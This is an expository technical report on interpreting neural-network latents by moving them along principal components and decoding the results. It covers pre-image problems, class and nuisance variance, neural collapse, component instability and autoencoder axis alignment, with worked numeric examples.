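# Moving a learned representation along its principal components and decoding the result: what the axes mean and when the images can be trusted

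## How the probe works: encode, find the directions, move, decode

A neural network that handles images turns each picture into lists of numbers and then works on those lists. The list, or vector, that it computes for one image at a chosen layer is a *latent*, and the set of all such vectors is the *latent space*. An *encoder* is a network that turns an image into a latent, and a *decoder* is one that turns a latent into an image. The numbers in a latent are unlabeled, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned need some way to visualize them.

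In a common version of the probe, the researcher encodes many images, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which their latents vary most, moves one latent along one of these directions, and decodes the result at each stop. The resulting row of pictures is called a *traversal*. If a face turns from left to right along the row, the researcher would naturally conclude that the network represents head pose along that direction. This conclusion depends on several assumptions about the PCA and the decoder, most of which the researcher has fixed before looking at any pictures.

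### Origins in face pictures and shape models

Sirovich and Kirby (1987) carried out the first half of the method in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, running PCA directly on pixels, without a network. They photographed 115 men, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, at 128 × 128 pixels, so each face was a vector of 16,384 grey levels. They subtracted the average face and computed the directions of greatest variance, which they called eigenpictures because each one is a picture. For faces cropped to the eyes and nose, the weights on about 40 leading eigenpictures reproduced a face to within roughly 3% error. The error was 2.4% and 3.9% for two women outside this set, and 7.8% for a face under deliberately poor light.

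Sirovich and Kirby wanted compression. Generating new examples by moving along the directions came with shape models. Cootes, Taylor and colleagues (1992), in *Training Models of Shape from Sets of Examples*, described a shape by labelled points and computed an average shape plus a small number of "modes of variation". In *Active Shape Models* (1995), the same group used such models to locate objects in images. One model represented resistors on circuit boards, using 32 points around each outline. Its first mode accounted for 66% of the variance, and varying it slid the resistor's body up and down its wire. The second accounted for 8% and changed the ends of the body from tapered to square. The drawings of these modes are traversals as this report uses the term, with a list of point positions in place of a latent.

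Active shape models also limited how far to move along each mode. A typical limit, given in Wang's (2012) *Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition*, is three standard deviations from the mean. Cootes and colleagues assumed that the training shapes fill a roughly ellipsoidal region, the "Allowable Shape Domain", and that any point inside it yields a shape broadly like the training ones. When the data curve, this assumption fails and staying within three standard deviations does not help. Cootes and colleagues showed such a case with a set of bending "worm" shapes. The landmark positions formed curved clouds whose centres lay outside the clouds, so even the mean shape was a poor worm. The first mode could only approximate the bending with straight lines, and the second supplied corrections to it.

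### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the encoder gives latents z₁, …, zₙ, each with d numbers.

1. Compute the mean latent μ and subtract it from every latent. Without this step, as García-González, Huerta and colleagues (2021) note in *A kernel Principal Component Analysis (kPCA) digest with a new backward mapping*, PCA typically needs one extra dimension to reach the same accuracy.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ, a d × d table of how the coordinates vary together.
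3. Solve C·vₖ = λₖ·vₖ for the eigenvectors vₖ and eigenvalues λₖ, and sort them by λₖ. The vector v₁ is the first principal component (PC1), v₂ the second, and so on, each at right angles to those before it.
4. Choose a starting latent z, a component k and a step a, and compute z′ = z + a·√λₖ·vₖ.
5. Decode z′, and repeat for a series of values of a.

The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the latents along vₖ, so its square root is the standard deviation, and a is the number of standard deviations moved. Because the components are at right angles, the move changes only the coordinate along vₖ. The sign of vₖ is arbitrary, since −vₖ solves the same equation, so it doesn't matter whether a property appears at +3 or at −3.

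In a two-dimensional example, the mean is zero, each coordinate has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Then λ₁ = 9 with v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), and λ₂ = 1 with v₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Starting from z = (2, 0) with a = 2, the move adds 2 × 3 × v₁ and ends at about (6.24, 4.24). The start was already 0.47 standard deviations from the mean along v₁, so a step of 2 ends 2.47 standard deviations away.

When the "latent" is just the PCA projection of the pixels, the decoder is x̂ = x̄ + W·z, where x̄ is the mean image, the columns of W are the first q components, and z holds the q coordinates. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, point out that projecting x̂ again returns exactly the same z, although projecting an image and then decoding it does not generally return the original image. So if you edit a coordinate and decode, projecting the result recovers the full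 edit, a guarantee that neural decoders lack.

### Four choices made before any image appears

PCA describes a particular collection of latents, so the first step is to choose the images used for the fit. Sirovich and Kirby aligned every face by eye with a cross-hair, one line through the pupils and one down the axis of symmetry, and rescaled the brightness using a patch under each eye. The alignment removed most of the variation in position, so position could hardly appear among their components. The number of images also matters, because n latents vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions, and so does their variety. Seifert, Shao and Mosk (2023), in *Noise-robust latent vector reconstruction in ptychography using deep generative models*, trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input) on handwritten digits and found that the latents effectively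 used 22 of their 128 dimensions. When the training set contained only the digit 4, the number fell to 13. The network changed along with the data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the PCA fit. Restricting the fit alone has a similar effect, though, because images of a single class contain no differences between classes for a component to capture.

The second choice is which layer to use. A network computes many successive representations of one image, and a PCA at one layer describes only that layer. In a convolutional network, a layer usually holds a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. The researcher can join the whole grid into one long latent, which keeps the layout, or average the vectors, which discards the differences between positions. Two studies of the same network may therefore examine quite different spaces.

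Rescaling the coordinates can change the first principal component (PC1). If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1, PC1 lies along the first. Multiplying the second by 20 raises its variance to 400, so PC1 then lies along the second. If the next layer's weights for that coordinate are divided by 20, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though PC1 has changed. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before the fit, or giving all latents the same length, is also a choice of scale, and a study needs to state which it made.

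The last choice is where to start and how far to move. Wang, working with 20 landmarks on each of 1,521 face images, started from the mean shape and varied one mode at a time between −3√λₖ and 3√λₖ. The first mode turned the face left or right, and the second changed the expression, "to some extent", from amazement to calmness. Seifert and colleagues used raw units, moving from −10 to 10 along each of the first two components, starting once from the average latent and once from the latent of a 4. Ten raw units are the same distance in latent space along any component, but in standard deviations they may be an ordinary distance along PC1 and an extreme one along a component with little variance. When a traversal starts at a real image, the image's own offset from the mean adds to the step, as in the worked example. A limit on the traversal should therefore apply to the final coordinate and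 not only to the step *a*, especially since decoded images tend to get worse as the move gets longer.

### Three kinds of decoder, and what each can answer

Researchers use the same formula for z′ to study different questions. Which question the decoded images are relevant to depends on where the decoder came from.

An autoencoder's encoder and decoder are trained together, usually to minimize the average squared difference between an image x and its reconstruction, so they adapt to each other. A traversal is therefore good evidence of what a direction means in that autoencoder, but not in a classifier or any other network trained for a different purpose. The decoder also influences the images. When Seifert and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a single digit, a 3 or a 4, it tended to "morph" other inputs into that digit. This is a *decoder prior*, a learned tendency to produce typical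 images whatever the latent. It helped them recover images from very faint diffraction patterns, because a decoder that produces mostly digits can guide the reconstruction when the data are poor. In a probe it can mislead, because the decoder may be what makes a 4 at the end of a traversal look clean.

An image generator turns random numbers into a picture through a series of layers, so it needs no encoder. The researcher samples many random inputs, records the latents at some layer, runs PCA on them and feeds an edited latent into the layers that follow. Those later layers serve as the decoder, so nothing has to be fitted, and the generator's own computation determines which image belongs to each latent. The traversal therefore shows directly what the generator does with a direction. However, the edited latent may not be one that the earlier layers would ever produce. If it lies in a region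 where they put hardly any latents, it is *off-manifold*, and the later layers' response to it may have little to do with their normal operation. The result also doesn't carry over to encoders, since a recognition network may have no direction for head pose even if a generator has a clear one.

If an encoder never had a decoder, as with a classifier, the researcher has to train one. The encoder is *frozen* (its weights do not change) while a new network learns to produce each image from its latent. This is the only arrangement that addresses what an existing encoder represents, but it is also the least direct. The encoder may have discarded much of the picture, and the decoder has to fill in what is missing. A decoder trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of all images that fit the latent, which looks blurry, while one trained to produce realistic images adds plausible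 detail. The decoder has also trained only on latents of real images. At an edited latent it has to extrapolate, so the picture depends on how it extrapolates as well as on what the encoder stored.

### The pre-image problem

The probe assumes that an edited latent corresponds to some image, but there may be no such image. A *pre-image* of a latent is an input that the encoder maps to it, or as close to it as possible. Researchers have studied the search for pre-images most thoroughly in kernel PCA, where the mathematics is explicit.

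Kernel PCA is a nonlinear version of PCA. It maps each image x to a point φ(x) in a feature space of very high, sometimes infinite, dimension and performs ordinary PCA there. A kernel function k(x, y) gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) without computing either point, and an image's coordinates along the components can be found using only kernel values between that image and the training images. This makes encoding easy, but decoding is hard because an edited point p lies in the feature space, and most points there are not φ(x) for any image x.

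With the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), k(x, x) = 1 for any image x, so every φ(x) has length 1 and lies on a sphere. A traversal follows a straight line, which meets a sphere in at most two points. If the traversal starts at the φ(x) of a real image, at most one other point on the line can have an exact pre-image.

The standard response is to settle for the nearest thing: find the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − p‖². N'konzi and Klus describe this problem as in general nonlinear and non-convex, with no guarantee that a numerical search reaches the best solution. For the Gaussian kernel the search takes a simple form, which Wang sets out:

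x ← Σ γᵢ·k(x, xᵢ)·xᵢ / Σ γᵢ·k(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training images and the numbers γᵢ encode the point p. Each round replaces the current guess with a weighted average of the training images, giving more weight to those close to the guess. The scheme is numerically unstable, and its result depends on the starting point. Wang started from the mean of the training data. He used the scheme to draw kernel PCA traversals of his face landmarks, again within three standard deviations, and found expressions very different from those along the ordinary components. He compared the drawings by eye, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the components and how much from the search.

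Later methods avoid the iteration. One family converts distances in the feature space into distances between images and uses these to place the pre-image, which works only for kernels where each distance in one space corresponds to a single distance in the other. Another takes a weighted average of the training images, with weights that fall as the distance d in the reduced space grows. García-González and colleagues object that the choice of weighting function is arbitrary, because 1/d, 1/d² and exp(−d) all give sensible but noticeably different images. Their method instead optimises the weights by encoding the candidate image again and bringing its coordinates as close as possible to the target, so the decoding includes a check on the image. They tested this on only one held-out frame from a video of a hand closing and opening, with 69 other frames for training.

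A third approach treats decoding as a regression problem. Any image can be encoded, so it is easy to produce pairs of coordinates and images and train a second model to predict the image from its coordinates. The widely used library scikit-learn does this, and a decoder trained afterwards on a frozen encoder works the same way. N'konzi and Klus found a case where this approach fails. Kernel PCA correctly separated points on two nested circles, but the regression decoder put some points from one circle onto the other. A researcher who saw only the decoded points would have concluded that the representation mixes up the two circles, even though the error came entirely from the decoder.

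N'konzi and Klus propose a decoder that needs neither search nor regression. It uses the *reproducing property* of kernel feature spaces, which means that the inner product of φ(x) with a function f in the space equals f(x). If f is the function that reads off the i-th pixel, its inner product with φ(x) is the i-th pixel of x, and its inner product with an edited point p gives a value for the i-th pixel of the decoded image. The argument requires either that the space contains these pixel-reading functions or that it can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region of inputs, which holds for the usual kernels. The resulting decoder is x̂ = x̄ + X̃·A·z, where X̃ holds the centred training images and A the coefficients from kernel PCA. This formula returns the exact pre-image if one exists, and with a linear kernel it reduces to the decoder of ordinary PCA.

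In tests on handwritten digits, the new decoder was sometimes less accurate than regression. With a Gaussian kernel, 50 components and clean images, regression had a mean squared error of 0.0031, compared with 0.0055 for the new decoder. At moderate noise the two were equally accurate. With a linear kernel, where the right answer is known, regression did much worse, with an error of 0.35 compared with 0.0053 for the new decoder. The new decoder was also about 160 times faster on 2,000 test images.

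Those tests reconstructed real images, clean or noisy, and never moved a point along a component, so they don't show how the formula behaves in a traversal. The decoder is a constant plus a linear function of z. Moving along component k therefore adds a growing amount of one fixed picture to the starting image, which makes the traversal a cross-fade. It can brighten one region while darkening another, but it cannot move an object smoothly across the frame, whatever the component encodes. The decoder also returns a picture for every p, even one far from any φ(x), with no indication that no pre-image exists.

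Neural encoders raise the same problem in a form that is harder to solve. If E is the encoder, the search is for the image x that minimises ‖E(x) − z′‖². There may be no image that encodes to z′. Many layers end in a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no image can produce a negative coordinate in their output. Encoders that scale every latent to length 1 put all images on a sphere, as the Gaussian kernel does, and a move off the sphere has no exact pre-image. There may also be many pre-images. N'konzi and Klus prove that an exact pre-image is unique when the feature space contains the pixel-reading functions, but an encoder that discards the background maps many different pictures to one latent, and the picture returned then depends on the decoder or the search. A search at least gives the remaining distance between E(x) and z′. A small distance confirms that some image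 encodes to a point near the edited latent, while a large one may mean that no such image exists or only that the search got stuck.

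## What variance can and cannot say about an axis

PCA ranks directions only by variance, which can be large for many reasons. The latents of a thousand photographs may spread widely along a direction because the photographs show different kinds of object, because the lighting varied, or because object type and lighting varied together. When class labels are available, a short calculation separates these cases.

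### How class differences enter the covariance

Suppose a share p_c of the images belongs to class c, whose latents have mean μ_c and covariance W_c. Each latent's offset from the overall mean splits into two steps, z − μ = (z − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ). Putting this sum into the covariance formula produces cross terms, but they vanish because the offsets from a class's own mean average to zero. This leaves

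C = W + B, with W = Σ p_c·W_c and B = Σ p_c·(μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ.

W is the *within-class covariance*, the average spread of latents around their own class mean. B is the *between-class covariance*, the spread of the class means around the overall mean. PCA uses only their sum.

Suppose two classes make up shares p and 1 − p of the images, and let δ be the difference between their means. The means then lie at (1 − p)δ and −pδ from the overall mean, so the between-class covariance is B = p(1−p)²δδᵀ + (1−p)p²δδᵀ = p(1−p)δδᵀ. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when the classes are equally common and 0.09 when one of them makes up 90% of the images. The variance due to class therefore depends on how many images of each class the researcher collected.

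Suppose an encoder represents photographs of cats and dogs with two numbers. The first separates the species, and the second varies with the brightness of the photograph. Brightness is a *nuisance factor*, a property that varies within a class and is irrelevant to the task. Within each species, the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The species means differ by δ = (4, 0).

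With equal numbers of cats and dogs, B adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance of the class axis. The class axis then has a total variance of 5, compared with 4 for brightness, so it is PC1. If the encoder stays the same but 90% of the photographs show cats, B adds only 0.09 × 16 = 1.44. The class axis then has a variance of 2.44, and brightness is PC1. The two axes switch order at a ratio of three cats to one dog, where both variances equal 4.

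Suppose the numbers of each species are equal again, but the dogs were photographed in brighter light, so δ = (4, 2). Then B = [[4, 2], [2, 1]] and C = [[5, 2], [2, 5]]. The eigenvalues are 7 and 3, and PC1 is (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to both axes. A traversal along PC1 changes species and brightness by equal amounts. This mixing comes entirely from the difference in lighting, since the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each species, but a researcher might conclude that the encoder entangles them. Running PCA on W alone would reveal the source of the mixing, because its leading component is pure brightness. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction that best separates the classes, gives W⁻¹δ = (4, 0.5), only 7 degrees from the species axis.

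With K classes, B has at most K − 1 directions with nonzero variance, because the weighted offsets of the class means sum to zero. If the classes are equally common and every pair of means is a distance D apart, each of those directions has between-class variance D²/(2K). When D = 4, this variance is 4 for two classes, 2.67 for three, 0.8 for ten and 0.08 for a hundred. The total between-class variance rises from 4 towards 8 as K grows, but it spreads over so many directions that none stands out. In the example, adding a third equally distant species would lower the variance along each class direction to 3.67, and brightness would become PC1.

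Some classes usually differ more than others. Suppose two of the three means are 2 apart and the third is 4 from both. The between-class variance is then 3.33 along the direction that separates the third class from the pair and 0.67 along the direction that separates the pair. Adding 1 to each for within-class variance gives 4.33 and 1.67, so the first direction becomes PC1. When PC1 does follow class in a varied collection, it is therefore more likely to reflect a coarse grouping like this one than any single category.

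### Neural collapse and tied variances

Classifiers trained on labels tend to shrink W. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme form in 2020 and called it *neural collapse*. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, summarize its four properties, which appear late in training at the last layer before the output:

- NC1: the within-class variability vanishes, so all images of a class get nearly the same latent.
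- NC2: the centred class means become equally long and equally far apart, an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- NC3: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- NC4: the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class mean.

Collapse is not ideal for a PCA probe, even though it leaves only class differences. If W is zero, PC1 must be a class direction, but NC2 does not determine which one, because the K − 1 class directions all have the same variance, D²/(2K). Any rotation of them is an equally good set of principal components.

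With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, whose vertices have the same variance along every line in its plane. PC1 could therefore run from cats to dogs, from birds to the midpoint of cats and dogs, or at any angle in between. Small accidents, such as a few extra images of one class or any remaining within-class spread, determine which direction the software returns. A second training run or a second sample of images could produce a different PC1, even if the network is equally well collapsed. The K − 1 directions are then meaningful as a group, but a traversal along any one of them shows an arbitrary contrast between classes.

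### How far real networks collapse

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four standard image sets and measured collapse on the training images. They measured NC1 as tr(W·B⁺)/K, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B (its inverse within the directions where the class means differ). With equally spaced means and many classes, this is roughly the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance along a typical class direction. At the last hidden layer, NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). It also decreased with depth, so a PCA at an earlier layer would include more within-class variation.

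The class means came less close to their ideal. The measure of NC2, which is zero when the means are exactly equidistant, fell from between 0.70 and 1.27 to between 0.19 and 0.27. The leading variances in these networks are therefore unlikely to be exactly tied, and PC1 may reflect which classes lie further apart. The measure doesn't give the size of the gaps between the variances, so a researcher has to inspect the eigenvalues.

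Larger and harder image sets show much less collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares results from the original 2020 experiments, in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on a subsample of ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. The 2026 paper found the same strong collapse on MNIST with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and treats incomplete collapse as normal in large-scale settings. When the ratio is above 1, the leading principal components could easily reflect variation within classes, such as pose or lighting.

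According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires prolonged training after the network has reached zero training error, although the trend towards it appears earlier. In the analysis in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), collapse progresses independently of the convergence of the training loss, so a low loss does not guarantee a small W. The same paper bounds the difference between the within-class variance on the training set and in the wider population. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the class, so it is loose for small classes. Researchers who run PCA on new images should therefore measure W on those images.

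PC1 can be a nuisance factor even when NC1 is very low, because tr(W·B⁺)/K covers only the directions in which class means differ. In the example with equal numbers of cats and dogs and δ = (4, 0), this measure equals 0.125, and it would still equal 0.125 if brightness had a variance of 400. The simpler ratio tr(W)/tr(B) covers every direction and would rise from 1.25 to about 100. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes a measure that covers every direction because it penalizes a network for variance the classifier ignores. The paper instead measures within-class and between-class spread inside the subspace that the classifier uses. This is sensible for studying classification, but PCA includes the ignored directions and may put one of them first, so high variance along a direction is not evidence that the later layers use it.

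Collapse can also be partial. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, all training latents of a class in a two-layer ReLU network end up pointing in the same direction but keep different lengths. Scaling every latent to length 1 would complete the collapse, so only a PCA done before scaling includes the variation in length.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found another side effect. Many units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of a given class, on average 24% of them for CIFAR-10 and 56% for CIFAR-100. If a component gives any weight to such a unit, moving one way along it from an image of that class makes the unit's value negative. A rectifier never outputs negative values, so no image has exactly the representation reached at any step in that direction.

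### Signs, near-ties and right angles

Even when two variances are close but not tied, sampling error can reverse their order or mix their directions. North's rule of thumb from climate research estimates the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ as about λ·√(2/n) for n independent samples. In the balanced cat-and-dog example, the variances are 5 and 4. With 100 photographs, the error on the larger one is about 0.7, nearly as large as the gap, so another set of 100 might well give brightness as PC1. With 10,000 photographs, the error is about 0.07, and the order is very unlikely to reverse.

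Climate scientists, who use PCA heavily, have seen components with similar variance swap order. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, examined winter air pressure over the North Atlantic. In a dataset based on observations, the second and third components account for 14.9% and 11.5% of the variance. Two runs of the same climate model, differing only in their starting conditions, ranked the corresponding patterns in opposite orders. Two southern patterns whose shares of the variance differ by about one percentage point swapped places 90% of the time in runs of one model and 54% of the time in runs of another, although Shields and colleagues caution that these percentages depend heavily on the sampling.

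Their results also suggest that first components are more dependable than later ones. They refitted the components on overlapping 100-year windows of three long simulations and correlated the patterns from different windows. In each simulation, at least 88% of the correlations exceeded 0.8 for the first pattern, but only 30% to 44% did for the third. The climate was changing in these simulations, so sampling error is only part of the explanation.

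A researcher can easily do the same with latents by refitting the PCA on random subsets of the images and checking whether each component returns. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to align the signs before comparing the fits. If two components keep swapping or blending while the plane they span stays the same, the plane is reliable but the individual axes are not.

Principal components must be at right angles, so they can mix factors that the encoder represents along separate directions, and more data does not fix this. Suppose pose and lighting vary independently, each with variance 1, but the encoder represents them along unit vectors u₁ and u₂ that are 53 degrees apart, so u₁·u₂ = 0.6. The covariance is u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ. Its first component lies halfway between u₁ and u₂, with variance 1.6, and its second lies along u₁ − u₂, with variance 0.4. Moving along PC1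 therefore increases both factors together, while moving along PC2 increases one and decreases the other.

Different datasets can also have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three sets of points in a plane: a single Gaussian cloud, a combination of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur. All three have identical principal components because PCA uses only the mean and covariance. Dyer and Kording suggest methods that don't require components to be at right angles, such as independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources. Another option is to rotate the leading components after the fit, which Shields and colleagues list as a way to get more localized and interpretable patterns, though they note that the choice of rotation is subjective.

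Rescaling can create or remove any of these problems. In the example with equal classes and δ = (4, 0), dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes both variances 1, which leaves PC1 undefined. In the version with 90% cats, dividing each coordinate by its *within-class* standard deviation leaves the class axis at 2.44 and reduces brightness to 1, so the class axis has the greatest variance again. This second rescaling requires labels and is reasonable if the question is how classes differ relative to the variation inside them. It doesn't show that class had the greatest variance in the original latents.

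### One smooth factor, several wave-shaped components

Many visual factors follow a curve, not the single straight direction assumed so far, and PCA then divides one factor among several components. Suppose a researcher photographs an object at evenly spaced angles on a turntable, and the inner product of two centred latents depends only on the difference t between their angles, so it can be written c(t). These inner products form a matrix with one row and one column per image. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives the images' coordinates along one component, up to scale.

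Such an eigenvector is a sine wave. Multiplying the table by the wave sin(θ + α) gives, for the image at angle θ,

Σ c(t)·sin(θ + t + α) = sin(θ + α)·Σ c(t)·cos t + cos(θ + α)·Σ c(t)·sin t.

The last sum is zero because c(t) = c(−t), so the result is the original wave multiplied by a constant. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) gives this proof for pixels whose covariance depends only on the distance between them, and the algebra is the same here. The proof also works for waves with two, three or more cycles per turn. Since α can take any value, these components come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency with equal variance.

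In the simplest case, the latents for a rotating object form a circle of radius 1, and PC1 and PC2 each have variance 0.5. Moving one standard deviation along PC1 from (0, 1) leads to (0.71, 1), which corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees but lies outside the circle, 1.22 from the centre. The same move from (1, 0) leads to (1.71, 0), which corresponds to no turn. Whether the object rotates in the decoded images therefore depends on the starting image, and no straight line can take it through a full turn.

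Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the full pattern for word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. They proved that if how often two words occur together depends only on their distance along some underlying scale, such as the time of year, the embeddings vary as sine waves along the principal components. For months, if the association decays exponentially with distance at a rate set by σ, the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)). When σ is large, the pair of components with two cycles has about a quarter of the variance of the first pair. Measurements on word embeddings and large language models closely matched the predicted shapes.

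They also treated scales with two ends, such as historical years. The same result suggests that, for a head turning from left profile to right profile, the first component would run roughly from one end of the range to the other. The second would have similar values at both ends and values of the opposite sign in the middle, so it would contrast frontal views with both profiles. A researcher who sees only the decoded images might mistake the second component for a separate property, when it is another function of the same angle. In an early example, the "worm" shapes of Cootes and colleagues, the second mode supplied corrections to the first.

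Recent work has found curves of this kind inside trained networks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that a language model's latents for the number of characters in the current line form a rippled curve. Sine and cosine components explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most possible. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) revisits the curve detectors of the image classifier InceptionV1, units that earlier researchers had studied one by one, and finds that they all read from a single continuous set of latents.

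Fel and colleagues also tested what happens when a method assigns one direction to each concept. They built artificial latents by adding points from known factors, which were lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A standard sparse autoencoder, which describes each latent with a few single directions, recovered about 53% of each factor's variance on average. Their own methods, which assign a small group of directions to each factor, recovered 93% to 97%. In DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, these methods typically found concepts with two to four dimensions. A traversal along one principal component also assumes that one direction is enough, although PCA differs from a sparse autoencoder.

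Higher-frequency waves of one factor can push another factor down the ranking. *Covariance and Principal Component Analysis on Riemannian Manifolds and Graphs* (2026) shows this with points on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with a long circle one way round and a short circle the other. PCA adapted to the surface put the long circle in components 1 and 2 and the short circle in 3 and 4. With kernel PCA and a Gaussian-type kernel of moderate width, the short circle first appeared in components 5 and 6, presumably because higher-frequency waves of the long circle came before it. With a wider kernel, the short circle did not appear in any consecutive pair among the first six components. A researcher who looks only at the first few components could easily miss such a factor.

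Principal components can look like waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn named this effect *phantom oscillations* in a 2023 paper on neuroscience recordings, and Dyer and Kording discuss it in their commentary. Signals that are smooth in time or space, or copies of one signal with small shifts, produce it. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the usual signature, in which each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance.

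*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows with a simple derivation how time shifts in a signal add principal components. In its example, each neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal z(t) with a small delay or advance τ. The shifted signal is approximately z(t) + τ·z′(t), so the variation in τ adds a component shaped like the derivative z′, and larger shifts add higher derivatives. The same holds for pictures of an object whose horizontal position varies slightly. The derivative of a bright object on a dark background is bright along one edge and dark along the other. Sirovich and Kirby's careful alignment of their face images would have reduced components of this kind.

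Wave-shaped components therefore don't show whether the encoder represents a real curved factor, the images were slightly misaligned, or smooth noise is present. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives the same warning about PCA plots of networks during training, where even a random walk produces regular curves with turning points. It treats its own turning points as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the loss on unfamiliar inputs, shows the same trend. For images with known factors, a comparable check is to plot each component's coordinate against each factor, such as angle or position. If several components are waves of one factor, the researcher should count them as one finding.

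### When training ties axes to variance

The encoder's training can give its axes more meaning than PCA alone can. An ordinary autoencoder's training doesn't do this, because the decoder can compensate for any rotation or rescaling of the latents. Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020), in *PCAAE*, add that autoencoders generally fill all the latent dimensions available, and conclude that simply running PCA on the latents is not useful. They instead trained one latent coordinate at a time, keeping earlier coordinates fixed and penalizing correlation with them. On images of ellipses, the first coordinate correlated with the ellipse's area at 0.97, and the other two correlated with measures of its shape at 0.61 and 0.72.

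A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) partly aligns its axes without being designed to. Its encoder outputs a mean and a noise level for each latent coordinate, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from the mean plus random noise of that size. A penalty discourages very low noise and means far from zero. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) showed that the alignment comes from a common simplification, adding the noise independently to each coordinate.

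They illustrate the mechanism with a small linear decoder that turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Adding noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² to x and y causes an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², because x affects the output much more than y. The penalty in effect fixes the product σₓσᵧ, so the best solution gives x less noise than y. If the product is 1, the lowest possible error is 24.5. Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees raises it to 52.4, because both coordinates then affect the output strongly. Training therefore favours axes with very unequal effects, as PCA does when it takes the largest source of variance first.

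For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version: when the noise-related part of the error is minimized, small moves along different latent axes change the image in perpendicular directions. They tested this with a score that is zero for perfect alignment. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes with known position, size and rotation, a VAE with a stronger penalty scored 0.76, a plain autoencoder 1.62 and a random decoder 1.86. When they allowed the noise to be correlated across coordinates, the score rose to 1.73, which supports their explanation. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where an ordinary VAE scored 1.59, a plain autoencoder 1.83 and a random decoder 2.11.

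The axes also fell well short of matching one factor each. On dSprites, the VAE with the stronger penalty scored 0.33 and the plain autoencoder 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how cleanly the axes separate the known factors. Because the theorem is local, an axis can also mean different things in different parts of the latent space.

Running PCA on a VAE's latents can undo the alignment. The decoder can compensate for rescaling here too, so only the penalty determines a coordinate's scale. The penalty is lowest when the coordinate's average squared mean plus its average noise variance equals 1. Coordinates that carry much information have little noise, so their means all have variance close to 1. Because these variances are nearly equal, small leftover correlations can determine the principal components. Traversing the VAE's own coordinates therefore makes more sense.

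Another type of training ties variance to how much the image changes. In a VAE, one unit along an axis may change the image greatly in one part of the latent space and hardly at all in another. *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (Kato, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents an autoencoder designed to avoid this. Training adds noise of the same variance σ² to every coordinate, and the model learns the distribution of the latents, whereas a VAE fixes that distribution in advance.

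With one latent coordinate, let s be how much the image changes per unit of latent. A larger s packs the latents closer together, so they take fewer bits to encode, which lowers the training loss by log s. It also makes the noise more visible, which raises the loss by λσ²s², where λ is the weight on reconstruction error. The total is smallest at s² = 1/(2λσ²). This value doesn't depend on the image, so s is the same everywhere. Kato and colleagues derive the same constant for every axis when there are many, and show that the axes change the image in perpendicular directions. Distances in latent space are then proportional to distances between images, a property called *isometry*. This holds assuming the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well.

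In an isometric autoencoder, PC1 is the direction along which the decoded images differ most, and one unit along it changes the image as much as one unit along any other component. Which direction becomes PC1 depends on how the researcher measures image differences. With squared pixel error, a change in lighting across the whole picture can count for far more than the small details that distinguish two breeds of dog, so PC1 may well be lighting. Kato and colleagues' method also accepts measures based on structural similarity, which would give a different ranking.

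Training a classifier does not tie a unit of latent distance to a fixed amount of change in the picture, and a decoder fitted after the classifier is frozen cannot alter the latents. To find out whether the classifier's PC1 follows class or a nuisance factor, a researcher needs images for which both are known.

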